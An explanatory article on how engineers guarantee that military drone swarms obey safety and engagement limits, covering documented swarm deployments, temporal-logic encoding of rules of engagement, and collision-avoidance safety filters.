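# Constraint guarantees for autonomous drone swarms in military use

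## Military drone swarms and what a constraint guarantee means

A military drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by exchanging information, while people supervise the group instead of flying each aircraft. Swarms can carry cameras, mines or bombs. Armed forces want them partly because one crew can run several drones, which saves labour, and partly because short-range messages between neighbouring drones are harder to jam than a long radio link to a pilot.

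A commander who uses a swarm still needs it to stay within limits, called constraints, such as a border that no drone may cross or a hospital that none may attack. When each drone has a pilot, the pilot applies these constraints, but in a swarm, onboard software applies at least some of them, possibly while no person has a working link to the aircraft. A guarantee is a justified statement that a constraint will hold, along with its assumptions and, if it is statistical, its probability. Engineers can give strong guarantees for some constraints on some drones. It is much less clear whether they can do so for a swarm whose behaviour comes from training, or whether such a guarantee would satisfy a military approval process, a legal review of new weapons, or the states that debate autonomous weapons in Geneva.

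### Separate drones, central control and swarms

News outlets often write "drone swarm" when they only mean many drones at once, as the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, has noted. More than 100 Iranian drones flew towards Israel in one attack in June 2025, including the Shahed-136, a cheap propeller-driven attack drone. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, crews load a Shahed's route as a list of waypoints before launch, and the drone generally cannot send information back or receive a new course. If defenders had shot down half of the drones, the rest would have flown on as before. Despite their number, these drones were flown separately, as a hundred drones with a hundred pilots would be. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian defence site, calls such an attack a salvo. It adds that drones can also follow synchronised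 plans without communicating, and that people on the ground may see little difference.

A group can instead take its plan from one central computer. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes such a system for cargo flights at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. The drones then fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. The planning software coordinates the drones, and the ministry describes no exchange between them. This is convenient for anyone who has to enforce a limit, because they can check one plan before takeoff.

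Under decentralised control, each drone chooses its own actions from what its sensors detect and from the messages that nearby drones send, with no such plan and no central computer in charge. The usual illustration is "boids", a simulation of flocking birds that the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Every simulated bird follows three rules, as Scientific American explains: stay close to the others, do not bump into them, and match their speed. A thousand birds following these rules look like a flock, although no rule describes the flock. This makes a decentralised swarm hard to check, because an inspector could read every line of the software on one drone and still not know what fifty copies of it will do together.

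Real swarms can fall somewhere in between. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told The Times of Israel (*In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting*, 2021) that in some swarms all the drones work as equals, while in others a few with more computing power command the rest. In the simplest case, a person controls one drone and four others copy it. With fifty in the air, one of the more capable drones might send five to one street and five to another, and the operator might not know in real time.

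Writers also disagree about when drones count as a swarm. Militarnyi's test is whether the drones share information, reassign tasks and adapt to losses. Scientific American sets the threshold at identifying targets without continuous human steering. Militarnyi's test is more useful, because a single drone could meet Scientific American's without coordinating with any others.

### Learned controllers

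A controller is the software that turns sensor readings and incoming messages into commands for the motors and, on an armed drone, for the weapon. Engineers can write one as a set of explicit rules, as Reynolds did for his birds, or train one. A trained controller is usually a neural network, which is a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, a common training method for control, the network flies simulated drones repeatedly. A scoring rule rewards outcomes such as reaching a destination and penalises outcomes such as a collision, and a training program adjusts the numbers to raise the scores. The finished controller may cope well with situations that nobody thought to write a rule for. But a penalty for leaving the permitted area only makes leaving rarer during training. Nothing in the finished network prevents it, and an engineer cannot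 tell from the numbers what the drone will do in conditions that the training left out.

People easily confuse learned control, decentralised control and learned target recognition. The boids flocking model is decentralised but involves no learning. A drone may use a neural network to recognise tanks and hand-written code to steer. A manufacturer that calls a swarm "AI-powered" could mean any of the three.

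### Limits on movement and limits on force

A safety constraint limits how the drones move, such as "keep at least ten metres from every other drone" or "stay inside this boundary". An engagement constraint limits what the drones may attack, where, when, how often and on whose authority. Examples are "attack only armoured vehicles" and "release no weapon unless an officer has approved the target in the last ten minutes".

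Safety constraints and targeting constraints differ in what a drone must determine to comply. A drone can measure its position and its distance from its neighbours with an error that engineers can estimate. When it has to recognise whether an object below is an armoured vehicle, the error depends on weather, camouflage, damage and what is parked nearby. For a constraint on authority, software can easily check for a valid approval but cannot determine whether the officer had good reason to give it. A swarm can therefore satisfy every safety constraint and still cause terrible harm. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), writing from the developers' perspective, count a system that navigates perfectly but hits the wrong target as an operational failure.

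### Three strengths of guarantee

Guarantees come in three strengths: a mathematical proof under stated assumptions, a statistical bound from tests, and a reasoned case built from several kinds of evidence. The rule "never leave this area", applied to small drones that can stop and hover, is simple enough to illustrate all three.

**Mathematical proof.** A proof shows that the rule holds in every situation that the assumptions allow. Say that a drone has a top speed *v*, can always brake at a rate of at least *a*, and measures its distance to the boundary with an error no larger than *e*. Separate software watches that distance and overrides the controller with full braking once the distance falls to a margin *m*. Braking takes hold after a delay of at most *t*. During the delay the drone covers at most *vt*, and it needs at most a further *v*²/2*a* to stop. A drone that starts at least *m*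 inside the boundary will therefore never cross it, provided that

*m* ≥ *e* + *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

For a drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a position error of 5 metres, the margin is 49 metres: 5 for the position error, 4 for the distance flown during the delay and 40 for braking. The proof does not depend on what the controller commands, so it works for both learned and hand-written controllers. It also covers a hundred drones, if each has its own braking software and they do not collide with each other.

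The guarantee depends on its assumptions. Scientific American mentions "spoofers", devices that transmit counterfeit satellite-navigation signals so that drones lock on to false positions. A spoofer that shifts the measured position by 200 metres far exceeds the assumed 5-metre error, and the drone may then cross the boundary even though its software works exactly as the proof describes. A strong tailwind or a damaged rotor could also invalidate the assumption about braking.

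**Statistical bound.** Engineers fly the drone many times and count the breaches. If the chance of a breach on any one flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which means the method would produce a bound that is too low in at most one test campaign out of twenty. So 300 flights without a breach support the claim that breaches happen on fewer than about 1% of flights, and 3,000 support 0.1%. Engineers don't need to understand how the controller works, which is an advantage when it is a neural network.

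The guarantee holds only if the test flights resemble the real ones, and in war an enemy has a strong incentive to make conditions differ. The risk of a breach also grows with the size of the swarm. If each drone independently has a 1% chance of leaving the area, the chance that at least one leaves is about 22% for 25 drones and 63% for 100. Breaches in a real swarm may not be independent, because drones that exchange information can pass on errors, and then this calculation does not apply.

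A **reasoned case**, which engineers also call an assurance case or a safety case, breaks the claim into smaller claims and sets out the evidence for each. For the area rule, the case might include the braking proof, bench tests with a damaged rotor, flights under jamming to measure how large the position error becomes, and a record of how crews check that they have loaded the right map. Such cases exist because a braking proof and successful test flights don't protect against other failures, such as someone entering the wrong boundary.

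A reasoned case usually yields no single number, and its value depends on the judgement of its reviewers. It is the weakest of the three in the sense that two competent reviewers can read the same case and disagree. A careful case may still be more useful in the field than a proof if it examines assumptions that the proof leaves unexamined. A good case often includes proofs and statistical bounds.

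### Who has swarms, as of December 2026

The best-documented combat use is Ukrainian. To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, describes attacks using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. In a common operation, a reconnaissance drone and two small bombers attack a trench. An operator assigns a search zone and gives the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the drones determine which bomber releases its bombs and when. The operation takes a crew of three instead of nine.

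The evidence of coordination here is fairly good. It comes from both the company and an officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. The officer also described an early fault in which the drones overloaded their network by exchanging too much information, which could not have happened to drones on preset routes. The scale is small, though, since the officer usually flew three drones, other units had flown up to eight, and Swarmer had tested 25. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the newspaper that this fell short of what many would call a full swarm. Militarnyi gave the same three numbers almost a year later and judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had achieved swarm warfare at scale.

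Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, give a much larger figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 with support from Swarmer's software. "Support" may well include flights by a single drone, so the figure doesn't show how often drones coordinated. They also write that an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. To Vima's account of the trench attack is less clear on this point. It could mean that the operator gives the command after the drones have found the enemy, or that the command comes first and applies to whatever they find, which is a very different arrangement for an engagement constraint.

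Other famous drone attacks of the war do not qualify as swarms. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Scientific American reports that operators flew them remotely, and that software trained on images of bombers took over if the signal failed. Each drone therefore had some autonomy, but there is no sign that the drones coordinated with each other. Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed-type drones are mostly salvos. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that those drones redistribute targets after losses, though some Russian decoys may relay communications.

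The Gaza case came earlier, in May 2021, and is harder to assess. The Times of Israel reported that the Israeli military flew small flocks of quadcopters, each watching its own patch of land for rocket launches, while other aircraft or ground units attacked the launch sites. The company commander reported more than 30 sorties. The newspaper stated that the drones all communicated with each other, and the Modern War Institute calls this a true swarm that made collective decisions, while conceding that little is known about it. But drones could watch separate patches without exchanging any information. According to To Vima, the Israeli military appears to have said nothing about swarming since, and some experts take the silence as a sign of technical trouble. Gaza is best treated as a probable swarm because the public evidence is thin.

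In March 2026, Chinese state television broadcast a full demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system that launches drones from a ground vehicle under the direction of a command vehicle. Liang's Global Times article *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026) summarises an assessment by the state-owned electronics company CETC. The company claims that the technology for swarms of identical drones is mature, including decentralised networking that lets a swarm recover from losses, and that reinforcement learning has moved swarms beyond fixed programming. It admits to gaps in mixed swarms and in swarms that must work under heavy interference. Because CETC is a state company assessing its own field in state media, its admissions are more informative than its claims. CETC also complains that the industry favours hype over results, and asks for more testing and validation.

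European work is mostly in trials and development. Fink and Westlake name two products for coordinating drones, Auterion's Nemyx and Altra, from the German company Helsing. A company photograph in Militarnyi shows a Nemyx test in Germany in December 2025. Other European news concerns single drones. Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus passed trials in November. The trials tested the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead. A human operator authorises each strike.

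According to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026), companies selected for a British scheme will train models for drone swarms on more than six million object detections from the war in Ukraine. Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) explains that the data are used to train systems that recognise and classify objects. They may help a swarm find targets, but they are not evidence that British drones can coordinate.

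The United States has tested coordination for a decade. In 2016 it released more than 100 small drones from three jet fighters, and the Defense Department said they showed "collective decision-making". In 2021, according to Scientific American, the US Air Force tested four guided bombs that communicated after release to assign targets.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this rank needs legislation,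 but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. US Southern Command has a separate body with nearly the same name, which MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* describes as a regional effort to counter cartels and help with disaster relief.

The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The plan suggests that many more autonomous systems will soon come up for approval under a US policy that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. It does not show that the United States is about to field swarms, because the mission's wording also covers drones that each have a pilot.

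## Writing rules of engagement as conditions a machine can check

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority that set out when and how its forces may use force. Officers write them for people, who can ask what a phrase means or work it out from the situation. Software needs the answer in advance. Before anyone can prove or test that a swarm obeys a rule, someone has to rewrite the rule as a condition that is either true or false for anything the swarm might do. This order is short enough to follow all the way through:

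> Attack only radar vehicles inside area A before 14:00, and stop on recall.

### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers often write such conditions in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for words like "always" and "until". They start by choosing basic statements that are true or false at each moment. This order needs five:

- *attack*: the drone is releasing a weapon
- *radar*: its target is a radar vehicle
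- *inside*: its target is inside area A
- *early*: the time is before 14:00
- *recall*: a recall signal is reaching the drone

For a single drone, the order then becomes

G(*attack* → (*radar* ∧ *inside* ∧ *early*)) ∧ G(*recall* → G ¬*attack*)

G means "always", → means "if ... then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first half means that whenever the drone releases a weapon, the target is a radar vehicle inside area A and the time is before 14:00. The second half means that if a recall signal arrives, the drone releases no weapon from then on. Without the inner G, the drone would have to hold fire only while the signal lasted and could fire again when it ended.

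Two more common symbols are F, which means "eventually", and U, which means "until". A natural way to write "no attack until an officer approves" is ¬*attack* U *approved*. But in the usual definition, U also requires the second condition to come true at some point, so if the officer never approves, even a drone that never fires violates the formula.

Writing the formula forces people to settle questions that the sentence left open. "Inside area A" could refer to the drone or its target. "Before 14:00" could refer to when the weapon is released or when it hits. "On recall" could mean when the commander sends the signal or when the drone receives it, which may be much later if the radio link is down. It is better to settle these questions before deployment than to discover afterwards how a programmer settled them.

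Like the braking proof, the formula applies to any kind of controller. It only forbids things, so a drone that never takes off satisfies it. Computer scientists call this a safety condition. They call a requirement that something eventually happen a liveness condition. An order to attack would be a liveness condition, so it would need the operator F.

### How close a drone came to breaking the rule

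A true-or-false check gives the same result for an attack one metre inside the border as for one a kilometre inside. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position, can distinguish the two. Each basic statement has a function *h* that is zero or positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. For *inside*, *h* can be the distance from the target to the border, with a minus sign if the target is outside.

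The robustness score keeps this number instead of only its sign. Software scores a whole formula by combining the numbers with fixed rules. "And" takes the smallest number, "or" takes the largest, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose a drone attacks three vehicles that are 80, 45 and 12 metres inside the border of area A. The score for "always attack inside area A" is the smallest of these distances, 12 metres. Moments without an attack don't lower the score, because the drone cannot break the rule then. If the third vehicle had been 3 metres outside the border, the score would have been −3 metres, and the two attacks inside the area would not have made up for it.

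If the last of the three attacks came 4 minutes before 14:00, the deadline score is 4 minutes, which engineers can't compare with the border score of 12 metres until they put both on a common scale. One option is to divide each score by its likely measurement error. With errors of 5 metres for position and 1 second for the clock, the border score becomes 2.4 and the deadline score 240. The combined score is the smaller of the two, 2.4. The border condition came closer to failing, but the rule would have held even if the measured position had been off by the full 5 metres. People choose the scale, and a different choice would change the score.

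### Counting drones instead of naming them

The formula above covers one drone. The obvious way to extend it to a group is to number the drones and repeat the condition for each. Rastgoftar, Jeannin and Atkins did this for flight in formation in *Formal Specification of Continuum Deformation Coordination*. They wrote separate conditions for each drone's distance from its planned position, from obstacles and from the edge of the permitted space, and one for each pair of drones to prevent collisions. The ten drones in their simulation make 45 pairs, and a hundred would make 4,950.

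Three leader drones form a triangle, and the other drones must stay inside it. If the permitted space has no inward corners and the leaders are within it, all the followers must be within it too, which reduces the checking required. The formation can also contract safely up to a limit found by calculation. In one example, it could shrink to 35% of its original width in any direction without a collision, provided that no drone strayed more than about 23 centimetres from its planned position.

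Numbering the drones works for a formation in which each has a fixed place, but it suits a military swarm less well, because the swarm may lose drones, and a task that names drone 7 becomes impossible once drone 7 is gone. The alternative is to count drones instead of naming them. *Automatic Control Synthesis for Swarm Robots from Formation and Location-based High-level Specifications*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, uses a statement for each region of the map that is true when at least one robot is there. "Always not region 4" then keeps every robot out of region 4, whatever the size of the swarm. The grammar also covers shapes, so a user can ask for a triangle in region 2 while another robot visits region 1.

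Chen and colleagues' software computes a plan that provably satisfies such a formula, if one exists. This took less than a second for an example with three requirements over four regions. They tested the method in simulation on 16 drones and 8 ground vehicles, and on 20 real ground robots. However, one central computer with access to every robot's position makes the plan and assigns the robots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some would call this a multi-robot system and not a swarm.

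*Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) extends counting to signal temporal logic. Its "swarm predicate" is true when at least *N* drones satisfy a condition, no matter which ones. A mission combines these counted tasks with safety conditions that apply to every drone and every pair of drones. The planner draws an ellipsoid around each group and plans a path for the ellipsoid, so the planning problem grows with the number of groups rather than the number of drones. It was faster than the comparison method for swarms of six or more drones. The proof assumes that each drone can accelerate as commanded in any direction, which real aircraft only approximate.

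Cheng and colleagues designed their language for tasks, but it can also express limits on force. Adding "not" turns a minimum into a maximum, so "not at least three drones attacking this vehicle" means at most two. "Not at least one drone attacking outside area A" means no drone attacks outside that area, as the example order requires.

Limits on a group of drones are harder to check than limits on a single drone. A drone can check alone whether its target is inside area A, but it needs messages from its neighbours to check whether two others are already attacking the same vehicle. If one message goes missing, a third drone may attack even though its own software found no breach. A condition that only counts drones can also be too weak, since "at least one drone has a working link to the operator" can be true when the drone about to attack has none.

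### Position, recognition and judgement

Every word in the example formula looks equally exact, but some are much easier for a drone to establish than others.

Time and position are measured, so engineers can require a robustness score at least as large as the measurement error, much as the braking margin included the position error. A proof about the measured distance then also holds for the real distance. The target's position is harder to measure than the drone's own because the drone has to estimate it from the direction of its camera. At 500 metres, a one-degree error in that direction moves the estimate sideways by about 9 metres. Engineers can still calculate such errors and add them to the margin.

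No sensor measures whether something is a radar vehicle, so the engineer has to replace *Radar* with a condition on the software's output, such as "the classifier reports a radar vehicle with at least 85% confidence". A proof can then show that the drone attacks only what the classifier labels a radar vehicle, but not that the label is right. The robustness score doesn't detect a wrong label either. If the classifier is 97% confident that a bus is a radar vehicle, the condition is met by a comfortable margin, with a score of +0.12 (0.97 − 0.85).

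*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon whose rules of engagement require it to distinguish targets from non-targets. The paper turns these rules into performance figures for the classifier, measured on known data before the mission. One figure is 85% precision on targets, which means that 15 of every 100 objects the classifier labels as targets are something else. A commander who reads "positively distinguish targets" would expect a check on the vehicle in front of the drone, but these figures describe only the classifier's past performance. The best available guarantee for this part of the order is therefore a statistical bound, however rigorous the logic around it.

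Other rules require judgement. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also forbids attacks on people who are surrendering. Neither rule has an agreed function *h*, because people can disagree about whether harm is excessive even when they agree on the facts, and soldiers can surrender in ways nobody listed beforehand.

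Akay and colleagues show what happens when someone supplies numbers anyway. They assume that good measures of ethical qualities already exist and ask how a computer should weight them. Their worked example compares two kinds of situation in which a commander might use the weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. They try three formulas for the weights:

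| Weighting method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the simulation results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference between the attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The preferred situation changes with the formula. The second method gives proportionality a weight of 0.93 because its simulated results differed more from what the expert had expected, not because the expert considered it so important. Akay and colleagues also argue that if casualties were high in every scenario, they should count for less, because they would not help to tell the options apart. This makes some sense for ranking options but would be a terrible way to decide whether to attack at all. They suggest that an autonomous system could use the same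 method when deciding whether to fire. A proof that the software calculated these weights correctly would not help a lawyer judge whether an attack was proportionate.

### Attempts to encode military rules

The best-known early attempt is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor sits between a drone's controller and its weapons and checks every proposed attack against the laws of war and the current mission's rules of engagement. It keeps the laws in a permanent store, which nobody can change without permission from two people, and the mission's rules in a temporary one.

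The check has three steps. First, any prohibition that applies blocks the attack. Second, at least one rule must require the attack, so an attack that no rule mentions does not go ahead. Third, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would cause the least unintended harm, then checks that harm against a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. The table allows only low damage at the second-lowest level of necessity and any level of damage at the highest. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical.

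They demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it could attack, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. In both cases, the governor received correct facts about what was on the ground, and the team named accurate target recognition as a major assumption. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that software can apply prohibitions consistently once it has the facts, but for proportionality it shows only that software can look up values in a table.

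Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, more modestly try to make orders that a human commander can understand and a robot can execute, and they leave moral judgement to the commander. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a project with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, divides a mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, such as a violated ethical constraint, and each outcome leads to a specified next phase. It expresses rules of engagement as time-outs, safe zones and points where the robot needs permission.

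The simplicity is deliberate. The school's first underwater robot, Phoenix, used a richer logic meant to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning, and the researchers concluded that they could not in general prove such missions correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite set of states and proved missions correct by checking every possible outcome. A mission with eight phases and three outcomes per phase has at most 6,561 combinations if no phase repeats, and a computer can check them in moments. Repeated phases need a stopping condition, such as a time limit or a maximum number of attempts.

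Software also checks the orders for gaps and contradictions. Brutzman and colleagues conclude that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders. At that point, they had a method for checking orders and had simulated four naval missions, from rescuing a sailor to fighting pirates. A later project summary, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describes work towards field experiments. The method is promising for the top level of a swarm's orders because the number of phases can stay small even when the number of drones is large. It does not cover how a learned controller behaves within a phase.

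*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal version of the same idea, in which a legal officer reviews rules of engagement that a machine then enforces clause by clause. For certain classes of attack, several officers would each have a separate software lock, and all the locks would have to open, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. According to the proposal, the commander's judgement would then apply to each engagement at machine speed, although the commander would have made that judgement earlier, without seeing the engagement.

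The ASIMOV programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, aims to produce benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. The programme does not build weapons or control software. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, and the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

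The most detailed published result is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Kitware, one of the seven contractors. *REBAR* breaks down five Defense Department principles for AI, such as "traceable" and "governable", into 135 things that a computer can observe in a simulation. The team tested a simulated drone in 215 configurations as it searched for targets such as a mobile radar system. The drone recognised military targets and civilian bystanders well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenarios, and the team concluded that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

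The drone could recognise bystanders, but none of the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concerns them. The conditions cover the confidence of the detection, the number of viewing angles and the consistency of the label.

The benchmark's scoring is less convincing. Each check has a difficulty, and the drone's score is the difficulty of the easiest check it passed. Failed checks drop out of the score and only lower a separate confidence figure. In the worked example, a drone passes checks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the easiest check, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67%. An official who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure. The benchmark also leaves out anything a simulation cannot measure, such as whether a hardware kill switch works, and the published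 test involved one drone, not a swarm.

### Rules that are written wrongly

A system can satisfy a formula perfectly when the formula is not what the commander meant. In the example order, it is enough to turn one arrow around:

G((*radar* ∧ *inside* ∧ *early*) → *attack*)

The formula means "attack whenever the target is a radar vehicle inside area A before 14:00". It requires attacks that the commander only permitted, and it forbids nothing. A drone that fired at everything it saw would satisfy it. The formula contains no contradiction, so a consistency check would pass it.

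Other errors come from unexpected definitions. In the grammar of Chen and colleagues, a user can ask robots to form a shape around a target in a given region. If the region contains no target, the statement counts as true when the robots form the shape anywhere in the region. This choice, which they explain, is sensible for their purposes because the task would otherwise be impossible. But an officer who saw "true" on a screen would reasonably conclude that there was a target.

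An enemy can also exploit a rule that works well in ordinary conditions. In the hardest of the four missions that Brutzman and colleagues studied, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to transmit a warship's electronic signals. A swarm ordered to respond at once to such signals attacks the ship, and the attack is a war crime even though the swarm followed its orders. In their alternative, the system must compare the signals with other information and obtain a human's authorisation before using lethal force. It reports the alert and searches for whoever is responsible.

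Reviewers can catch some of these mistakes by testing the formula on concrete cases and comparing the results with their own answers. One such case is a radar vehicle parked beside a full school in area A at 13:50. The original sentence and the correct formula for the example order both permit the attack.

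## Collision and boundary limits enforced by safety filters

Engineers have their strongest guarantees for constraints such as "stay at least five metres from every other drone" and "stay inside area A". The braking rule described earlier enforces such constraints crudely, by braking as hard as possible at the last moment. Most safety filters are gentler, checking each command between the controller and the motors and changing it only as much as the constraint requires. As with the braking rule, the proof holds for any controller, including a person with a joystick.

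### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Many filters use a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*). Here *x* is the state of the system, such as the positions and velocities of the drones. The function is zero or positive while the state is safe and negative otherwise, like the functions behind the robustness score. The filter allows a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under that command. Engineers choose the function α, which must be zero when *h* is zero and increase with *h*. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

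Suppose *h* is a drone's distance from a border in metres, and its maximum approach speed is α(*h*) = 0.5*h* metres per second. The drone may approach at up to 20 metres per second from 40 metres away, at 5 from 10 metres away, and not at all at the border. If it always heads for the border at the highest permitted speed, it halves the distance about every 1.4 seconds, so the distance never reaches zero. Any other permitted behaviour keeps the drone at least as far away. A drone that starts in the safe set, meaning the states where *h* is at least zero, therefore never leaves it. If a gust pushes the drone across the border, *h* becomes negative and the same condition forces the drone back.

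Usually many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the controller's request. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖*u* − *û*‖² over all commands *u* that satisfy the condition,

where *û* is the requested command. For common models of motion, each constraint rules out every acceleration on one side of a straight line. The filter picks the nearest point in what remains. If the controller requests 4 metres per second squared towards a border and 2 along it, and the constraint allows only 1 towards it, the filter commands 1 towards the border and still 2 along it. A request that satisfies every constraint passes through unchanged.

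### Two drones with limited braking

Distance alone is a poor barrier function for real drones. Two drones that are 6 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second have not yet broken a five-metre rule, but no command can stop them from breaking it. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, therefore built speed into the function:

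*h* = √(2(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(*d* − *D*)) − *v*

Here *d* is the distance between the drones, *D* the minimum separation, *v* the closing speed, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the maximum braking of each drone. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still brake in time. Only speed along the line between the drones counts, because sideways motion turns them around each other.

Two drones 25 metres apart with a minimum separation of 5 metres have 20 metres in which to brake. Each can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If both brake, their closing speed falls by 10 metres per second every second, and the highest safe closing speed is √(2·10·20) = 20 metres per second. If only one brakes, it is √(2·5·20), or about 14 metres per second. A filter designed for both drones to brake could allow a closing speed of 20 metres per second, and if only one then braked, they would collide at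 about 12 metres per second.

The lower figure also depends on the other drone holding its velocity, which Wang and colleagues assume for moving obstacles. If the other drone instead accelerates towards the first at 5 metres per second squared, the first drone's braking only cancels that acceleration, and no closing speed is safe. The filter thus protects members of a swarm from each other, but not from an enemy interceptor or a member that an enemy has taken over.

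One computer could run the optimisation for the whole swarm, but the number of pairs grows quickly with swarm size. Wang and colleagues instead divide each pair's condition between the two robots in proportion to their braking ability, so the more agile robot does more of the avoiding. If each robot meets its own share, the pair meets the whole condition. A robot can also ignore robots too far away to pose a threat yet. For 100 simulated robots, the central calculation took 238 milliseconds per step on a laptop and the decentralised one took 8. But robots without central coordination start avoiding each other earlier and move more slowly through crowded areas.

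In a mixed swarm, a drone may not know how hard its neighbours can brake. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, proved that the collision-avoidance guarantee still holds if every robot underestimates its neighbours' limits. Each robot starts with a low estimate and raises it when it observes a neighbour accelerating harder. Their update rule never lowers the estimate, which would be a problem in combat because neighbours would overestimate the braking ability of a drone that had braked hard and later lost a rotor.

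The experiments used small numbers of robots in laboratories. In the 2017 paper, eight wheeled robots swapped places in a confined space under controllers designed to make them collide, and the filter prevented every collision. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a robot laboratory that outside researchers use remotely. The laboratory wraps their code in the same kind of filter, so preventing collisions doesn't depend on their code. *Safe certificate-based maneuvers for teams of quadrotors using differential flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) reported that the method also worked on a team of real quadrotors.

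### A trusted controller in reserve

Barrier functions are one form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted mechanism monitors a complex controller during operation and intervenes when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, distinguishes filters like the one described above, which adjust commands gradually, from the older Simplex approach, which hands control to a backup controller that engineers have already verified. The backup must keep the aircraft safe but does not have to fly it well. The tutorial notes that verification methods have historically trailed new control methods by years or decades, and runtime assurance lets engineers use a new controller before they can verify it.

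*Collision-Free 3D Flocking Using the Distributed Simplex Architecture* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues) gives every drone its own copy of this arrangement. At each decision, a drone calculates how far each barrier function could fall before the next decision if every drone involved did the worst possible thing. If any function could drop below zero, the backup takes over. The original controller resumes only when the margin is clearly larger, at twice the switching threshold in the paper's experiment, so that the drone doesn't keep switching between the two. Some drones can be on backup while others fly normally.

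In the test, eight simulated drones had to pass three box-shaped obstacles using the boids flocking rules, with added rules for reaching a target. With these rules alone, drones came too close to each other and to the obstacles. With the backup available, they never did, and the backup was in control only 7.8% of the time. These results come from one 50-second run with the backup and one without. The guarantee also requires that all the drones use the architecture, sense each other accurately and decide at the same moment.

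If a safety filter shares a computer with the learned controller, one crash or one hacker could disable both. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, propose a separate analog circuit on each vehicle that can veto unsafe commands even if the software is compromised, though so far they have only simulated the circuit. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) puts the monitor on isolated hardware. In its model, a drone could meet a target of one hazardous failure per ten million flight hours only if the monitor catches more than 99.91% of faults.

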